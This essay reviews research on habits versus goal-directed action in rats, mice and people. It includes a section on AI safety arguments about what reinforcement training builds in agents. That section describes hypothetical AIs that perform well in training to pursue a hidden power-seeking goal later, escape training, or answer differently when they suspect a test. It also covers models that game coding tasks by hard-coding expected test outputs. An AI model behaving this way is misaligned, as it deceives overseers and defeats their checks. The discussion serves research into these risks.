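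Defenders of the habit account can protect it in a similar way, by saying that people who adjust to a change in the fruit game formed a habit but suppressed it. Wood and colleagues tested this idea by reanalysing response times from three experiments by De Houwer and colleagues. After the values changed, people responded more slowly to the items designed to create habits, though the gap narrowed over 36 trials. This fits suppression, but the reanalysis did not test whether those items had been harder from the start. In a reply, *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, De Houwer's team calls the reanalysis misleading and reports that a finer analysis supports goal-directed accounts.

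Slips under time pressure offer a more promising test. In one experiment that Wood and colleagues describe, people practised pressing certain keys for unfamiliar letters, then learned that different keys were correct. They pressed the new keys when they had time but went back to the old ones when they had to hurry. Their goal is unlikely to have changed whenever the deadline was short, so this result counts against the idea that they had some other reason to prefer the old keys.

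Action slips could come from a planner that uses outdated information. Köster, Buabang and colleagues (2021), in *Are Action Slips Goal-Directed after All?*, propose that people slip because they misremember which action leads to which outcome. *A Goal-Directed Account of Action Slips* also attributes slips to outdated information. On this view, someone in a hurry is pursuing the right goal but recalls an old way of reaching it.

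An experiment could test whether slips come from recalling what a key used to earn or from a direct link between stimulus and response. Each practised key would earn its own reward. After changing the correct keys, the experimenter would make one of the old rewards worthless and check that participants no longer wanted it. People in a hurry should then slip less often towards the key that earned that reward if they are recalling what it used to earn, but as often as before if the stimulus triggers the response directly. To avoid relying on another null result, the experimenter would have to decide in advance how small a difference counts as none, and test enough people to detect a larger one.

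## Opposed views of what training builds in artificial agents

Rats and people begin an experiment with brains that evolved to both plan and form habits. A network that starts from random connections can do neither, so training must build any such ability. AI safety researchers disagree about what training will build. Some expect a collection of responses, each tied to the situations in which it earned reward. Others expect strong and varied training to produce a general planner, or a planner that keeps reflexes learned earlier in training. They have argued mostly in essays, often about agents more capable than any that existed at the time, so the views below are largely predictions.

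### Reward strengthens whatever earned it

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against the common assumption that a trained agent will want reward. He says that reward instead "chisels" patterns of thought into the agent's network. In one example, a person trains an agent by pressing a reward button whenever the agent puts trash in a can. While the agent is tidying, its network is processing information about trash, cans and movements, so the reward strengthens rules such as "if trash appears near the centre of view, grab it". The button has played no part in the agent's choices, so the reward doesn't strengthen an interest in it. If the agent later works out what the button does, it still has no learned reason to press it.

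The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly to make rewarded actions more likely. Take an agent that can only grab or not grab. Let h be its tendency to grab in some situation and p = 1/(1 + e^(−h)) the resulting probability. The simplest rule of this kind is

h ← h + αr(a − p)

where a is 1 if the agent grabbed and 0 if it didn't, and r and α are again the reward and the learning rate. The term a − p is an action prediction error like the one in Miller and colleagues' model of habit, except that here reward multiplies it. The rule is therefore close to Thorndike's law of effect. Reward sets the size of the change, and the agent need not represent it at all. If grabbing stops paying, r is zero and h stays where it was. (Practical versions usually subtract the expected reward from r, so an unrewarded response does fade.)

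Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that these agents need not aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the only reward is at a goal that is also the only red object around, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Evolution similarly selected animals for passing on their genes without making that their aim. Some learning methods provably converge on the policy that earns the most reward, but the proofs require the agent to explore far more than a real agent could. Turner says that if the proofs applied to people, a person's learning algorithm could force them to become a drug addict.

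Quintin Pope and Turner extended the idea to people in shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes a shard as an influence on decisions that past reward has formed and particular contexts activate. When a friend smiles, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time, this builds a lasting influence in favour of friendship.

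A shard can be more flexible than a fixed response. Someone who values friendship can plan a reunion months ahead, and Turner expects rules about trash to develop into something that steers the agent towards a tidy room from many starting points. He therefore allows for goals, but expects an agent to have several, which grew out of whatever it was doing when it was rewarded.

Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. This is plainly true of an agent programmed to search for the plan with the highest predicted reward. Turner also concedes that varied training could strengthen thoughts about reward, because they would help with every task, while a rule about trash helps with only one.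 The essay also does not analyse agents that start out as language models. This is a large gap because many agents now start that way, and a model that has read about training may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen.

### When search beats stored responses

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask when training would produce a network that plans. They call such a network a "mesa-optimizer", meaning that it searches internally for options that score well on an objective it represents. A system doesn't qualify as an optimizer just by getting good results. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so.

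Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training need not produce a planner. Chess has too many positions for such rules to be enough, and the strongest programs that Hubinger and colleagues knew of combined learned judgements with a search that programmers had built in. In their view, this is because stored responses have to cover every situation in advance, while a search only has to solve the current one.

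They express this in a toy model. Training has P bits of effort to spend, where each bit halves the set of policies still in the running. The agent will face N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building a search that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x), and training divides whatever is left among stored responses for the N situations. Each situation then receives

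(P − f(x))/N + x

and training should choose the x that makes this largest. An extra bit of search is worth building as long as it costs less than N bits. Suppose, purely for illustration, that P is 1,000 and f(x) is 5x²:

| Situations (N) | Bits from search | Bits from stored responses | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 99.5 | 100.5 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
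| 1,000 | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 1 |

Search contributes almost nothing when there are ten situations, but everything when there are a thousand. This depends heavily on the assumption that the situations have nothing in common, because a response that worked in several of them would reduce the storage needed.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that the list of turns that solves one long maze may take longer to describe than a program that can solve any maze, so a training process that favours short descriptions might produce the program even if it only ever used one maze. This can be consistent with the work of Moskovitz and colleagues, who used description length to explain habits. Their maze simulation showed that a preference for short descriptions can favour a general method of getting somewhere and still discard a rarely needed distinction about where to go.

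Other pressures work against planning. A penalty on computing time favours responses that training has worked out in advance. Training also proceeds by small improvements, and a partly formed search algorithm may not improve performance. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought it was then generally better to do most of the optimisation during training and leave behind "a network of highly-tuned heuristics". They expected networks that can store intermediate results to be more likely to plan, and language models can now store such results by writing out their reasoning.

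A learned planner may also have the wrong goal. If every door in training was red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors might have learned to reach red things. Placed among blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it would skilfully go to a red object. An observer could easily take this for a fixed response to red, though the agent might plan a new route each time.

### Whether varied training produces a single goal

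Thane Ruthenis's *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* takes the case for planning further, arguing that training in varied enough environments pushes agents towards becoming wrapper-minds, whose thinking all serves one fixed goal. Ruthenis agrees that stored responses are faster and often just as good, and that shard theory describes a real stage of development, but argues that training keeps altering an agent until it needs little more correction. For example, an agent rewarded for putting trash in cans might learn to clear the floor instead, which works until it finds a carpet to sweep the trash under. If environments vary enough, every such substitute goal will fail somewhere, so only an agent that aims at whatever the reward measures will never need correcting. Because some environments leave no room for distraction, Ruthenis expects training to remove the agent's other interests too.

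A commenter on the essay objects that its argument confuses how an agent decides with what it wants. A clever agent with a different goal could work out which behaviour earns reward and produce it throughout training, so training would have nothing to correct. The commenter also calls the argument circular, because if every counterexample only shows that training was not varied enough, the claim is just that strong enough selection for a kind of agent produces that kind of agent. Enough variety might take a trillion episodes, and a capable agent could have settled on a different goal or escaped from training long before then.

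Ruthenis then offered a different argument, that an agent must be able to devise new responses as it goes if its environment is too varied for all the necessary ones to fit in memory. The commenter agreed, but saw no reason why this ability should control the agent's behaviour. "In a strange place, think about how to get back to a familiar one" is itself a response to a context, and an agent could follow it by using a planner and then carry on as before. The two nearly agreed on what a capable agent can do, but still disagreed about what controls it.

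*Value Formation*, also by Ruthenis, describes how control might pass to the planner. In this account, training first builds stored responses that do fairly well, and then the planner, a general search. Connecting the search directly to reward would bypass the responses and lose the practical knowledge in them, which the search can't yet interpret. Because training makes only small improvements, it connects the search to the responses instead. The responses determine which problems the search works on, make it less likely to choose some plans, and sometimes override its decisions. The search gradually infers the purpose of each response and merges these purposes into broader goals.

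Ruthenis's example is a woman who instinctively shies away from murder. She concludes that what she really dislikes is people dying, and is then willing to kill a serial killer. Once she has adopted the broader goal, the old aversion no longer affects her decision. The result depends on the order of events. A person who has enjoyed reading about spiders for years in a country with few of them may decide that they like spiders before discovering an urge to run away from them. A response can also survive if it interferes with planning by blocking the line of thought that would eliminate it. Ruthenis suggests that this is how some people keep absolute moral rules.

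The story is coherent, but the step from understanding a response to adopting its purpose is weak. A person who works out why they bite their nails doesn't usually adopt that purpose as a goal, and a planner could likewise treat its own reflexes as obstacles. The story also assumes that goals can be separated from the responses that carry them. *Clean vs messy goal directedness*, by Joe Carlsmith, describes a common version of this assumption, in which an AI has a "goal slot" whose contents training can change without altering the machinery that pursues the goal. In a messier network, changing the goal might require rebuilding part of the planner.

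Planning could also remain confined to certain contexts. *Context-dependent consequentialism* describes a hypothetical AI that carefully chooses which experiment to run but sees no reason to hack into a server for more computing power, though it could. The essay raises two possible replies, that training will select against such a system or that the system will change when it reflects on itself. These are essentially Ruthenis's two arguments, and they have the same weaknesses here.

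### Reflexes beneath a planner

Scott Alexander suggests in *Willpower, Human and Machine*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that future AIs may suffer from weakness of will. Training first gives a network something like reflexes, some of which may later develop into a planner that sits on top of the rest. At first the planner is worse than the reflexes at most things, so the network also needs a way of deciding which to rely on, and this will at first heavily favour the reflexes. With enough training, the balance should shift towards the planner. Until then, the planner may settle on one action while a reflex produces another, as when someone on a diet finishes a bag of crisps. Alexander expects single-minded AIs eventually, and says he is unsure whether willpower in people works this way.

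In theories of animal habit such as Daw and colleagues', control passes in the other direction, from a planner to cached values. Alexander's network begins with reflexes because it doesn't have a planner yet. Both could be right, since a network might acquire a planner over the whole of its training and then stop using it for heavily practised tasks. But if an agent that can already plan gets more training on a single task, Alexander's account suggests that it will make fewer outdated responses, while the animal theories suggest that it will make more.

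### Which patterns training selects

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes reflexes and planners in one framework. In this framework, a "cognitive pattern" is any computation in the network that influences its actions, including both Turner's trash-grabbing rule and a general desire for reward. A pattern gains influence if the actions it produces cause training to strengthen it.

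Their main example is an AI that writes code and earns reward for passing tests and for a high score from a second model that judges its work. At least three kinds of AI could get the maximum reward:

- One seeks reward itself, or something closely tied to gaining influence through training.
- Another has a long-term goal, such as acquiring power, and does well in training so that it can pursue the goal afterwards.
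- A third has a "kludge", a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce the same behaviour. These can include rote patterns and flat rules about actions, such as not cheating when a certain signal is present.

Fixed responses can therefore earn as much reward as planning. Whether a patchwork of narrow motives suffices depends on how many different incentives training contains. If developers calculate reward in only a handful of ways, one narrow motive for each may be enough. In 10,000 episodes built from four kinds of task, all but four repeat a kind the AI has met before, so it may already have a suitable rule. If every episode is of a new kind, the AI has no tailored rule for any of them. It can still succeed through a general motive if it can work out what would earn reward in a new situation, and training then strengthens that motive. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to language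 models learning general patterns instead of memorising their training text. A general pattern helps with many passages, so training strengthens it many times.

Specific responses have the advantage of speed, since they need no reasoning from a distant goal. This advantage is not decisive, because a planner can keep fast responses for routine use and override them when necessary. Simplicity may favour a general motive, since one motive can replace many rules. Training also stops well short of producing the best possible behaviour. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have earned more reward, so they stay close to what they learned from imitating text.

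The biggest difficulty for the model is that early events in training can shape later ones. An AI that gets caught cheating a few times early on may never try a subtler form of cheating that would have been rewarded. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that if such effects are common, looking at what earns the most reward won't reveal much about what training builds in an AI.

Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" to predict behaviour and make no claim about the mechanism. They point out that any behaviour can be described this way, because one can always credit an AI with a motive to do exactly what it did in exactly that context. A table that listed an action for every situation would count as a patchwork of motives. The model can therefore be used to predict which behaviour training is likely to favour, but not to determine whether a planner or a fixed response produces it.

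### Where the predictions differ

Many of the essays' predictions are implicit. The table shows what seems to follow from each essay when a user tells a trained agent that the goal has changed, when the agent meets an unfamiliar situation, and when a language model has learned to refuse harmful requests.

| View | The goal changes | The situation is unfamiliar | Trained refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
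| Context-triggered responses | Old responses continue where their triggers appear | Behaviour depends on which familiar features are present | Hold for requests that resemble those in training |
| One general planner | Behaviour adjusts at once if the change matters to the planner's own goal | The agent competently pursues that goal, even if it is the wrong one | Hold while refusing serves that goal |
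| Reflexes beneath a planner | Old responses sometimes win, but less often after more training | The planner takes over if no reflex is triggered | May persist against the planner's judgement |
| Selection model | Narrow training leaves more outdated responses | General motives do better and gain influence if training continues | Vulnerable if complying earned more reward |

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides some evidence on the first two situations. Brown and Young trained 108 agents in small mazes, which the agents saw as images. Twelve agents learned to reach one object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and the other 96 then trained with a second goal object. The researchers then tested each agent in 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen, and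 recorded which object it reached first.

The agents were still attracted to features of their first goal object after training on a second, even if the second lacked those features. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents became more attracted to it and learned less about the second object's new features. Reversing the order of training could therefore change an agent's final preferences.

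These preferences were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and assumed that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88%. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

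Since every training maze was new, the agents cannot have been replaying a memorised series of moves. The persistence of old preferences supports Turner's idea that reward leaves lasting traces of an agent's history. It doesn't show whether the agents planned, because a score for each object could come from separate attractions to red and to crosses or from a planner's ranking of its goals. The results are also weak evidence against Ruthenis, whose argument concerns training with far more variety than one or two goal objects.

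An experimenter could distinguish a fixed response from planning towards an old goal by changing the route as well as the goal. For example, the old object could remain in view in a layout unlike any from training, where the only path to it first leads away from it. An agent that plans to reach the object should take the detour, while one that is simply drawn towards it should get stuck against the nearest wall. A robot that repeated a practised movement where the movement could no longer achieve anything would be an even clearer case of a fixed response.

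Refusals allow a similar test. A model that has learned to refuse questions about poisons could be given a case where answering is plainly the only way to save someone who has swallowed one. The model should still refuse if the topic alone triggers the refusal, but should answer if it is a planner that has adopted the purpose behind the rule, as in *Value Formation*. If a reflex and a planner compete, the model's reasoning might favour answering and the model might refuse anyway. The results would be hard to interpret if the model treated the case as a possible test, because a planner with quite different goals could then give whichever answer it predicted its developers would approve.

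Experimenters could also vary the number of different incentives while keeping the total amount of training the same. Hubinger and colleagues' argument and the selection model both suggest that agents with more varied training will give fewer outdated responses when the goal changes. Turner could accept this and still deny that the agents would seek reward. Settling that point would require offering them reward without the completed task, or the completed task without reward. Experiments on planning and reward-seeking in trained networks have begun to address both questions.

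Researchers disagree about which description fits current language models. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026, attributes much of their bad behaviour, perhaps most of it, to a kludge of motives that did well in training, alongside a more general drive to appear successful. In the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant sees "miscellaneous habits" that probably helped in training and no longer do, and another replies that evidence from a growing number of models contradicts this. *Why do models task game* examines models that only seem to complete a task, for instance by writing code that just outputs the answers the tests expect. Such a model might be following a crude heuristic, or it might be trying to do what the user wanted and misjudging what that was. If the user explains beforehand that an honest report of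 failure would be more useful, a model that was misjudging should stop, but one following a heuristic may well continue.

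## Does long training make an action fixed? Experiments on rats, mice and people

The belief that practice turns actions into habits comes largely from experiments in which rats pressed one lever for one kind of food. In 1982, the psychologist Christopher Adams rewarded one group of rats for 100 lever presses and another for 500, then gave them an aversion to the food by making them ill. In a later test without rewards, the aversion reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second. Dezfouli and Balleine found the same change in rats between 120 and 360 deliveries of sucrose. They devalued the sucrose by letting the rats eat their fill, so the effect doesn't depend on one way of devaluing the food.

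More training does not always make an action more fixed. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi (2017) trained three groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days on a schedule with an average wait of 60 seconds between rewards. Before the test, the rats had an hour to eat either that reward or ordinary chow. Only the rats trained for eight days pressed less after filling up on the reward. The 16-day group's failure to press less looks like a habit, but the two-day group had hardly practised and may not yet have learned what pressing brought them.

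The type of food can also affect whether an action becomes fixed. In an experiment from *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, five rats pressed a lever for sucrose solution and five for grain pellets. Both groups pressed at similar rates during training, yet only the sucrose group became insensitive to devaluation. Ten rats are too few to explain the difference, but similar amounts of practice can evidently produce different results.

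### Switching a habit off

Experiments on rats with brain damage suggest that long training does not replace goal-directed control, because animals that lose the habit can still adjust. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine reported in 2004 that rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stayed sensitive to devaluation after training that made healthy rats insensitive. The corresponding region in people is the putamen, as Gillan and colleagues note. Killcross and Coutureau had reported a similar result in 2003 in rats with damage to the infralimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex. Damage to the neighbouring prelimbic cortex instead made rats insensitive even after brief training.

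These lesions were permanent and were made before training, so they may have prevented a habit from forming. Manusky and colleagues avoided this problem by silencing the dorsolateral striatum only around the tests. All their mice first learned that every press brought a drink, then moved to schedules with unpredictable waits. One group had two daily sessions with an average wait of 30 seconds, and the other had seven. Among 27 mice, those with two sessions pressed less after drinking their fill of the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other flavour. Those with seven sessions pressed about equally in both cases. They also pressed more than the two-session group in the omission test, where each press delayed the next drink, and still did the following day.

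The team silenced the region by using a virus to give its neurons an artificial receptor, which suppressed their activity when the mouse received a particular drug. Control mice received a similar virus without the receptor, and all 39 mice in this comparison got the drug before each test. Among the long-trained mice, devaluation reduced pressing in those with the receptor (p = 0.015) but not in the controls (p = 0.26). Silencing also made the long-trained mice press less in the omission test.

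The region had worked normally during training, so these mice had presumably formed the habit. They must also have kept some knowledge of which flavour the lever brought, because they favoured the flavour they still wanted. This is good evidence that goal-directed control persists after a habit has formed, at least after a week of practice. However, the 27 mice in the training comparison included controls from the silencing experiment, so the two results are not fully independent.

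### Faster rewards and more of them

An animal that trains for longer usually presses the lever more, gets more rewards and spends more time with the lever. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) tried to separate some of these factors. In each of three experiments, they gave 24 male rats 15 sessions with two levers, which appeared one at a time in alternating blocks.

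In the first two experiments, one lever earned food pellets and the other a vanilla-flavoured sucrose solution. Half the rats were on a rich schedule, with an average wait of 15 seconds before a press could earn another reward. The rest were on a lean schedule, with an average wait that rose to 90 seconds over the first few sessions. The experimenters then made one of the two foods unpleasant by pairing it with illness, and tested the rats on both levers without reward.

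In the first experiment, every block lasted five minutes, so rats on the rich schedule earned about three times as many rewards as rats on the lean schedule. Devaluing the food did not reduce pressing in the rich group, but rats in the lean group pressed less for the food they now disliked. Either the faster rewards or the greater number of them could have caused this difference. In the second experiment, Hu and colleagues therefore ended each block after a set number of rewards, and gave rats on the lean schedule more rewards in total.

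| Experiment | Average wait | Total rewards | Pressing for the devalued food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 seconds | 1,400 | No detectable reduction |
| 1 | 90 seconds | 470 | Reduced |
| 2 | 15 seconds | 470 | Reduced |
| 2 | 90 seconds | 1,400 | Reduced |

Insensitivity appeared only when rewards were both frequent and numerous. Time at the levers cannot explain this, because the rats that spent by far the longest there remained goal-directed. In the second experiment, blocks lasted about 24 minutes on the lean schedule and one minute on the rich one.

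The evidence for this combination is only suggestive. In the first experiment, devaluation had a significant effect in one group of 12 rats and not in the other, but the difference between the two effects was not significant (p = 0.09). Rats on the rich schedule also pressed more overall during the test.

In the third experiment, both levers earned the same pellets, one on the rich schedule and the other on the lean one. Twelve rats learned to dislike the pellets, and 12 did not. The aversion reduced pressing on both levers, but more on the rich one, although it had delivered only 235 pellets compared with 700. The rats that disliked the pellets also kept more of their earlier pressing on the rich lever than on the lean one. Hu and colleagues speculate that frequent rewards strengthen goal-directed and habitual control at the same time, so that an action can become both more sensitive to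 its outcome and harder to abolish.

Hu and colleagues describe earlier work that may help explain Iguchi's puzzling result. In experiments with a single lever, moderately trained rats were sensitive to devaluation when the average wait for a reward was 15 seconds, but not when it was 45. With more training, the rats on the slower schedule became sensitive too. When rewards are rare, a rat may need many sessions to discover that pressing causes them. Training would then make its behaviour more goal-directed at first and habitual later, so a comparison of only two amounts of training could show either trend.

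### Why two actions and two foods help

Some rats remain goal-directed even after very long training. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, rats that could choose between two levers earning different foods were still sensitive to devaluation after extensive practice. Rats that had only one lever and received the second food for free became insensitive to devaluation. Experience with two foods was therefore not enough to keep behaviour goal-directed, and the rats also had to perform a different action to earn each food.

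One reason comes from Dickinson's theory that habits take over once steady pressing hides the correlation between presses and food. A rat with one lever for pellets and another for sucrose spends some of its time on the sucrose lever, when it neither presses for pellets nor gets any. Switching between levers therefore keeps exposing the rat to the correlation, however steadily it presses each one. Daw and colleagues attribute the same finding to the rat's more limited recent experience with each action.

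Hu and colleagues' results do not entirely fit Dickinson's explanation. The theory assumes a short-term memory, but their levers appeared in separate blocks with a one-minute gap, so a rat would have to compare its experience across several minutes. In their third experiment, behaviour also stayed goal-directed when both levers earned the same food, although previous work had found that two levers had this effect only if they earned different foods. Hu and colleagues suggest that using a different schedule on each lever made the levers easier to tell apart.

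Having two actions seems to delay habits in rodents or make them less likely, but it doesn't rule them out. Turner and Balleine's rats had two levers and became insensitive to devaluation when a reliable signal indicated which one to press. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* reports that mice with two levers and two rewards pressed less for the devalued reward after short training but not after extended training. These results matter for the experiments on people, most of which also used two actions, often with a different reward for each.

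### Attempts to train habits in people

For years, the main evidence that overtraining produces habits in people was a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues. Participants pressed keys in a brain scanner to earn M&Ms or Fritos. Sixteen trained for one day and 15 for three. They then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant. The one-day group pressed less for that snack afterwards, but the three-day group kept pressing. Activity in the putamen also increased with practice, as one would expect if the putamen plays the same role in people as in rats.

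de Wit and colleagues failed to find an effect of overtraining in five experiments:

| Task | People | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press pedals to avoid electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Press pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press keys to earn coins | 43 | 32 trials per picture | 160 trials per picture |
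| Press keys to earn snacks (New York) | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses |
| Press keys to earn snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses |

People in every experiment responded less when the outcome had lost its value. In the shock task, disconnecting one electrode cut responses on that side by 74%, while responses on the side where people still expected shocks fell by 2%. The noise task came closest to showing an effect of training (p = 0.062), but adjustment did not decline steadily as training increased. People with 48 trials per signal adjusted somewhat less than those with four, but people with 96 adjusted about as well as those with four.

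The two snack experiments closely copied Tricomi and colleagues' procedure, but without the scanner. In both, the data were almost four times as likely if training had no effect on sensitivity as if it did. The Amsterdam team then added a faster test, in which each picture appeared for only 0.8 seconds and people had to respond only for the snack they preferred. However long they had trained, they pressed about 22 times for that snack and fewer than three times for the other.

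Small differences in procedure might explain the conflict with the original study. Tricomi and colleagues told people only on the first day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a snack, so the one-day group heard this shortly before the test and the three-day group heard it two days earlier. De Wit and colleagues repeated the instruction every day. The scanner might also have been stressful enough to weaken goal-directed control. But Gera and colleagues later repeated the study in a scanner and found no effect of overtraining. Pool and colleagues also found no effect in a study at several laboratories.

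Three days may be too short. de Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which new everyday habits took 66 days to form on average, with a range of 18 to 254. Banca, Herrojo Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Action sequence learning, habits, and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, trained 33 healthy people and 32 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder for a month. Participants practised two sequences of six finger movements every day on a phone app that worked a little like a piano, and each had to complete at least 2,400 correct sequences in total.

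Both groups became fast and consistent enough to meet the researchers' standard for automatic performance. When they later chose between a practised sequence and a new one, both groups still took account of which paid more money. Patients favoured the familiar sequences only when the choice depended on physical effort, possibly because performing them had become rewarding in itself. A month of practice can therefore make an action automatic without making people ignore money. But this was a less strict test than standard devaluation, because people saw what their choices earned, and even someone with a habit could have learned from the results.

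### Three days of pressing for coins

The null results might also come from the devaluation test. Molinero and colleagues used contingency degradation to look for habits in three preregistered experiments. A circle, a square or a triangle on the screen signalled which key could earn coins. Over three days, people had 24 two-minute blocks of practice with one shape and six with another. The experimenters then changed the odds without warning so that people would earn more by not pressing.

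The table gives the proportion of one-second periods in which people pressed, first during training and then after the change:

| Experiment | People | Less practised shape | More practised shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 88% → 36% | 90% → 38% |
| 2 | 57 | 88% → 63% | 92% → 62% |
| 3 | 147 | 91% → 38% | 91% → 40% |

Four times as much practice made no detectable difference. In the first experiment, Molinero and colleagues saw a hint of more persistent pressing for the practised shape when they looked only at each person's first test (p = 0.062). They designed the third experiment to check this with nearly three times as many people, and did not find it again (p = 0.38).

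People still pressed quite often when it cost them money, particularly in the second experiment. After each block, they rated how far pressing produced or prevented the coins, on a scale from 100 to −100. The average rating after the change was around −27 in the first experiment but only about −5 in the second, where many people apparently hadn't noticed that pressing now prevented coins. In all three experiments, people who still thought pressing helped tended to press more, and pressing in the false belief that it earns coins is still goal-directed.

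In the first and third experiments, but not the second, people had already encountered a similar change on the first day, with a shape they had barely practised. This may have taught them to watch for changes. If so, part of their apparent resistance to forming habits came from experience with tests for habits.

### Answering in a hurry

Every test so far gave people enough time to think, or asked them only to hold back a response. A habit might appear if people had to act before they could work out what to do. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 study by Hardwick and colleagues that tested this. People practised matching responses to pictures, then learned that some of the matches had changed, a procedure called remapping. In the test, they had to respond exactly on the last of four evenly spaced tones. The picture appeared at an unpredictable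 moment before that tone, so the experimenters controlled how long people had to prepare.

After 4 or 20 days of practice, people gave their old responses more often than after little practice, but only when they had to hurry. Molinero and colleagues found this effect when people had 300 to 600 milliseconds to respond. With more time, people chose correctly. Molinero and colleagues also note that extending practice from a few days to several weeks made little difference, so most of the effect of training seems to come early.

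In remapping, however, the old response is wrong because the rule has changed, and people may still want the outcome just as much. Rafei and colleagues therefore compared remapping directly with devaluation. Online participants played a character who meets people and visits the countryside by volunteering for four organisations. Each organisation appeared as a coloured building, and players had to learn whether to contact it by phone or go there by bike. They practised 1,440 times over six days.

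On the seventh day, 29 players learned that their character was bored with either people or nature, so they should stop contacting the organisations that led to it. Another 28 learned that two organisations now preferred the other form of contact. Both groups had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response. Rafei and colleagues measured outdated responding in the devaluation group as

1 − [P(press | outcome wanted) − P(press | outcome not wanted)]

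This measure is 0 for someone who always responds for the wanted outcome and never for the unwanted one, and 1 for someone who responds equally for both. The equivalent measure for remapping compares correct responses to the unchanged organisations with old responses to the changed ones.

| Time to prepare | Devaluation | Remapping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.5 seconds | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.5–0.8 seconds | 0.32 | 0.19 |
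| 0.8–1.1 seconds | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 1.1–1.4 seconds | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Extra time nearly eliminated outdated responses after remapping but did little to reduce them after devaluation. The raw count of responses for the unwanted outcome rose slightly with more time, though much of the increase came from two people who did the opposite of what they were told.

Part of the difference probably arises because the tests require different responses. After devaluation, the correct response is to do nothing, which is also what a person does when they run out of time. When players had the least time to prepare, they failed to respond to about a fifth of the organisations whose outcome they still wanted. The same failures would have looked like good self-control if the outcome had been unwanted. After remapping, doing nothing is wrong, so people have to replace one response with another.

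Du and Haith also found that, after a single day of training, old responses intruded much more when people had to switch to a new response than when they had to hold back. They found an effect of practice on holding back only when they used associations people had learned long before the experiment, such as A with 1 and B with 2.

The devaluation group also became worse at remembering which organisation led to which outcome, correctly matching 93% on the first day but only 79% on the seventh. Players who remembered less tended to distinguish less between wanted and unwanted outcomes, though this link was significant only after Rafei and colleagues excluded the two people who had reversed the instructions. Forgetting the outcomes would explain why extra time barely helped, although all players practised the matches again before the final test.

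Everyone in this study had six days of practice, so it cannot show how much practice the old responses needed. Du and Haith's result suggests that one day can be enough. Time pressure is a good way to reveal that an earlier response still competes with a new one, but it gives less support to the idea that long training creates the competition.

### When people still want the reward

Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues instead concluded from their failed replications that the task creates habits within a day, so further training adds little. In both studies, most people, including those with one day of training, hardly changed their pressing after eating their fill of a snack.

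Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people were still working for the snack on purpose, perhaps because they wanted some for later or thought that a good participant earns a lot. The researchers therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that stood for money. After training, they told people that one of the two would now reduce their earnings.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues analysed 107 students, 55 of whom had trained for one day and 52 for three. As they had predicted, the amount of training did not change how much people cut back on pressing for the harmful outcome. They had also predicted that everyone would fall into a single goal-directed group, but a cluster analysis found two groups, one of 71 people who adjusted a lot and another of 36 who adjusted less. Most people in the second group still adjusted to some extent.

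Of the students trained for three days, 77% belonged to the more sensitive cluster, compared with 56% of those trained for one day (p = 0.041). If the task created strong habits in a day, two more days should not have made people more flexible. The longer training may have helped them understand the task.

Before the test, the students rated how pleasant they found each outcome. Those who still rated the harmful one relatively highly tended to adjust their pressing less (the rank correlation between the strength of the devaluation and the change in pressing was 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed the two snack studies and found weaker correlations, of 0.20 and 0.28. People's loss of hunger made no clear difference.

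These correlations make it likely that earlier studies counted some goal-directed people as habitual, but they are too small to account for everyone who kept pressing. The analyses were exploratory, and the true relationship could be stronger because a few rating scales may measure desire poorly. Using money also changed more than the strength of the devaluation. People warned about losing money are told fairly directly what to do, whereas people who have just eaten a lot of crisps must decide for themselves whether that is a reason to stop.

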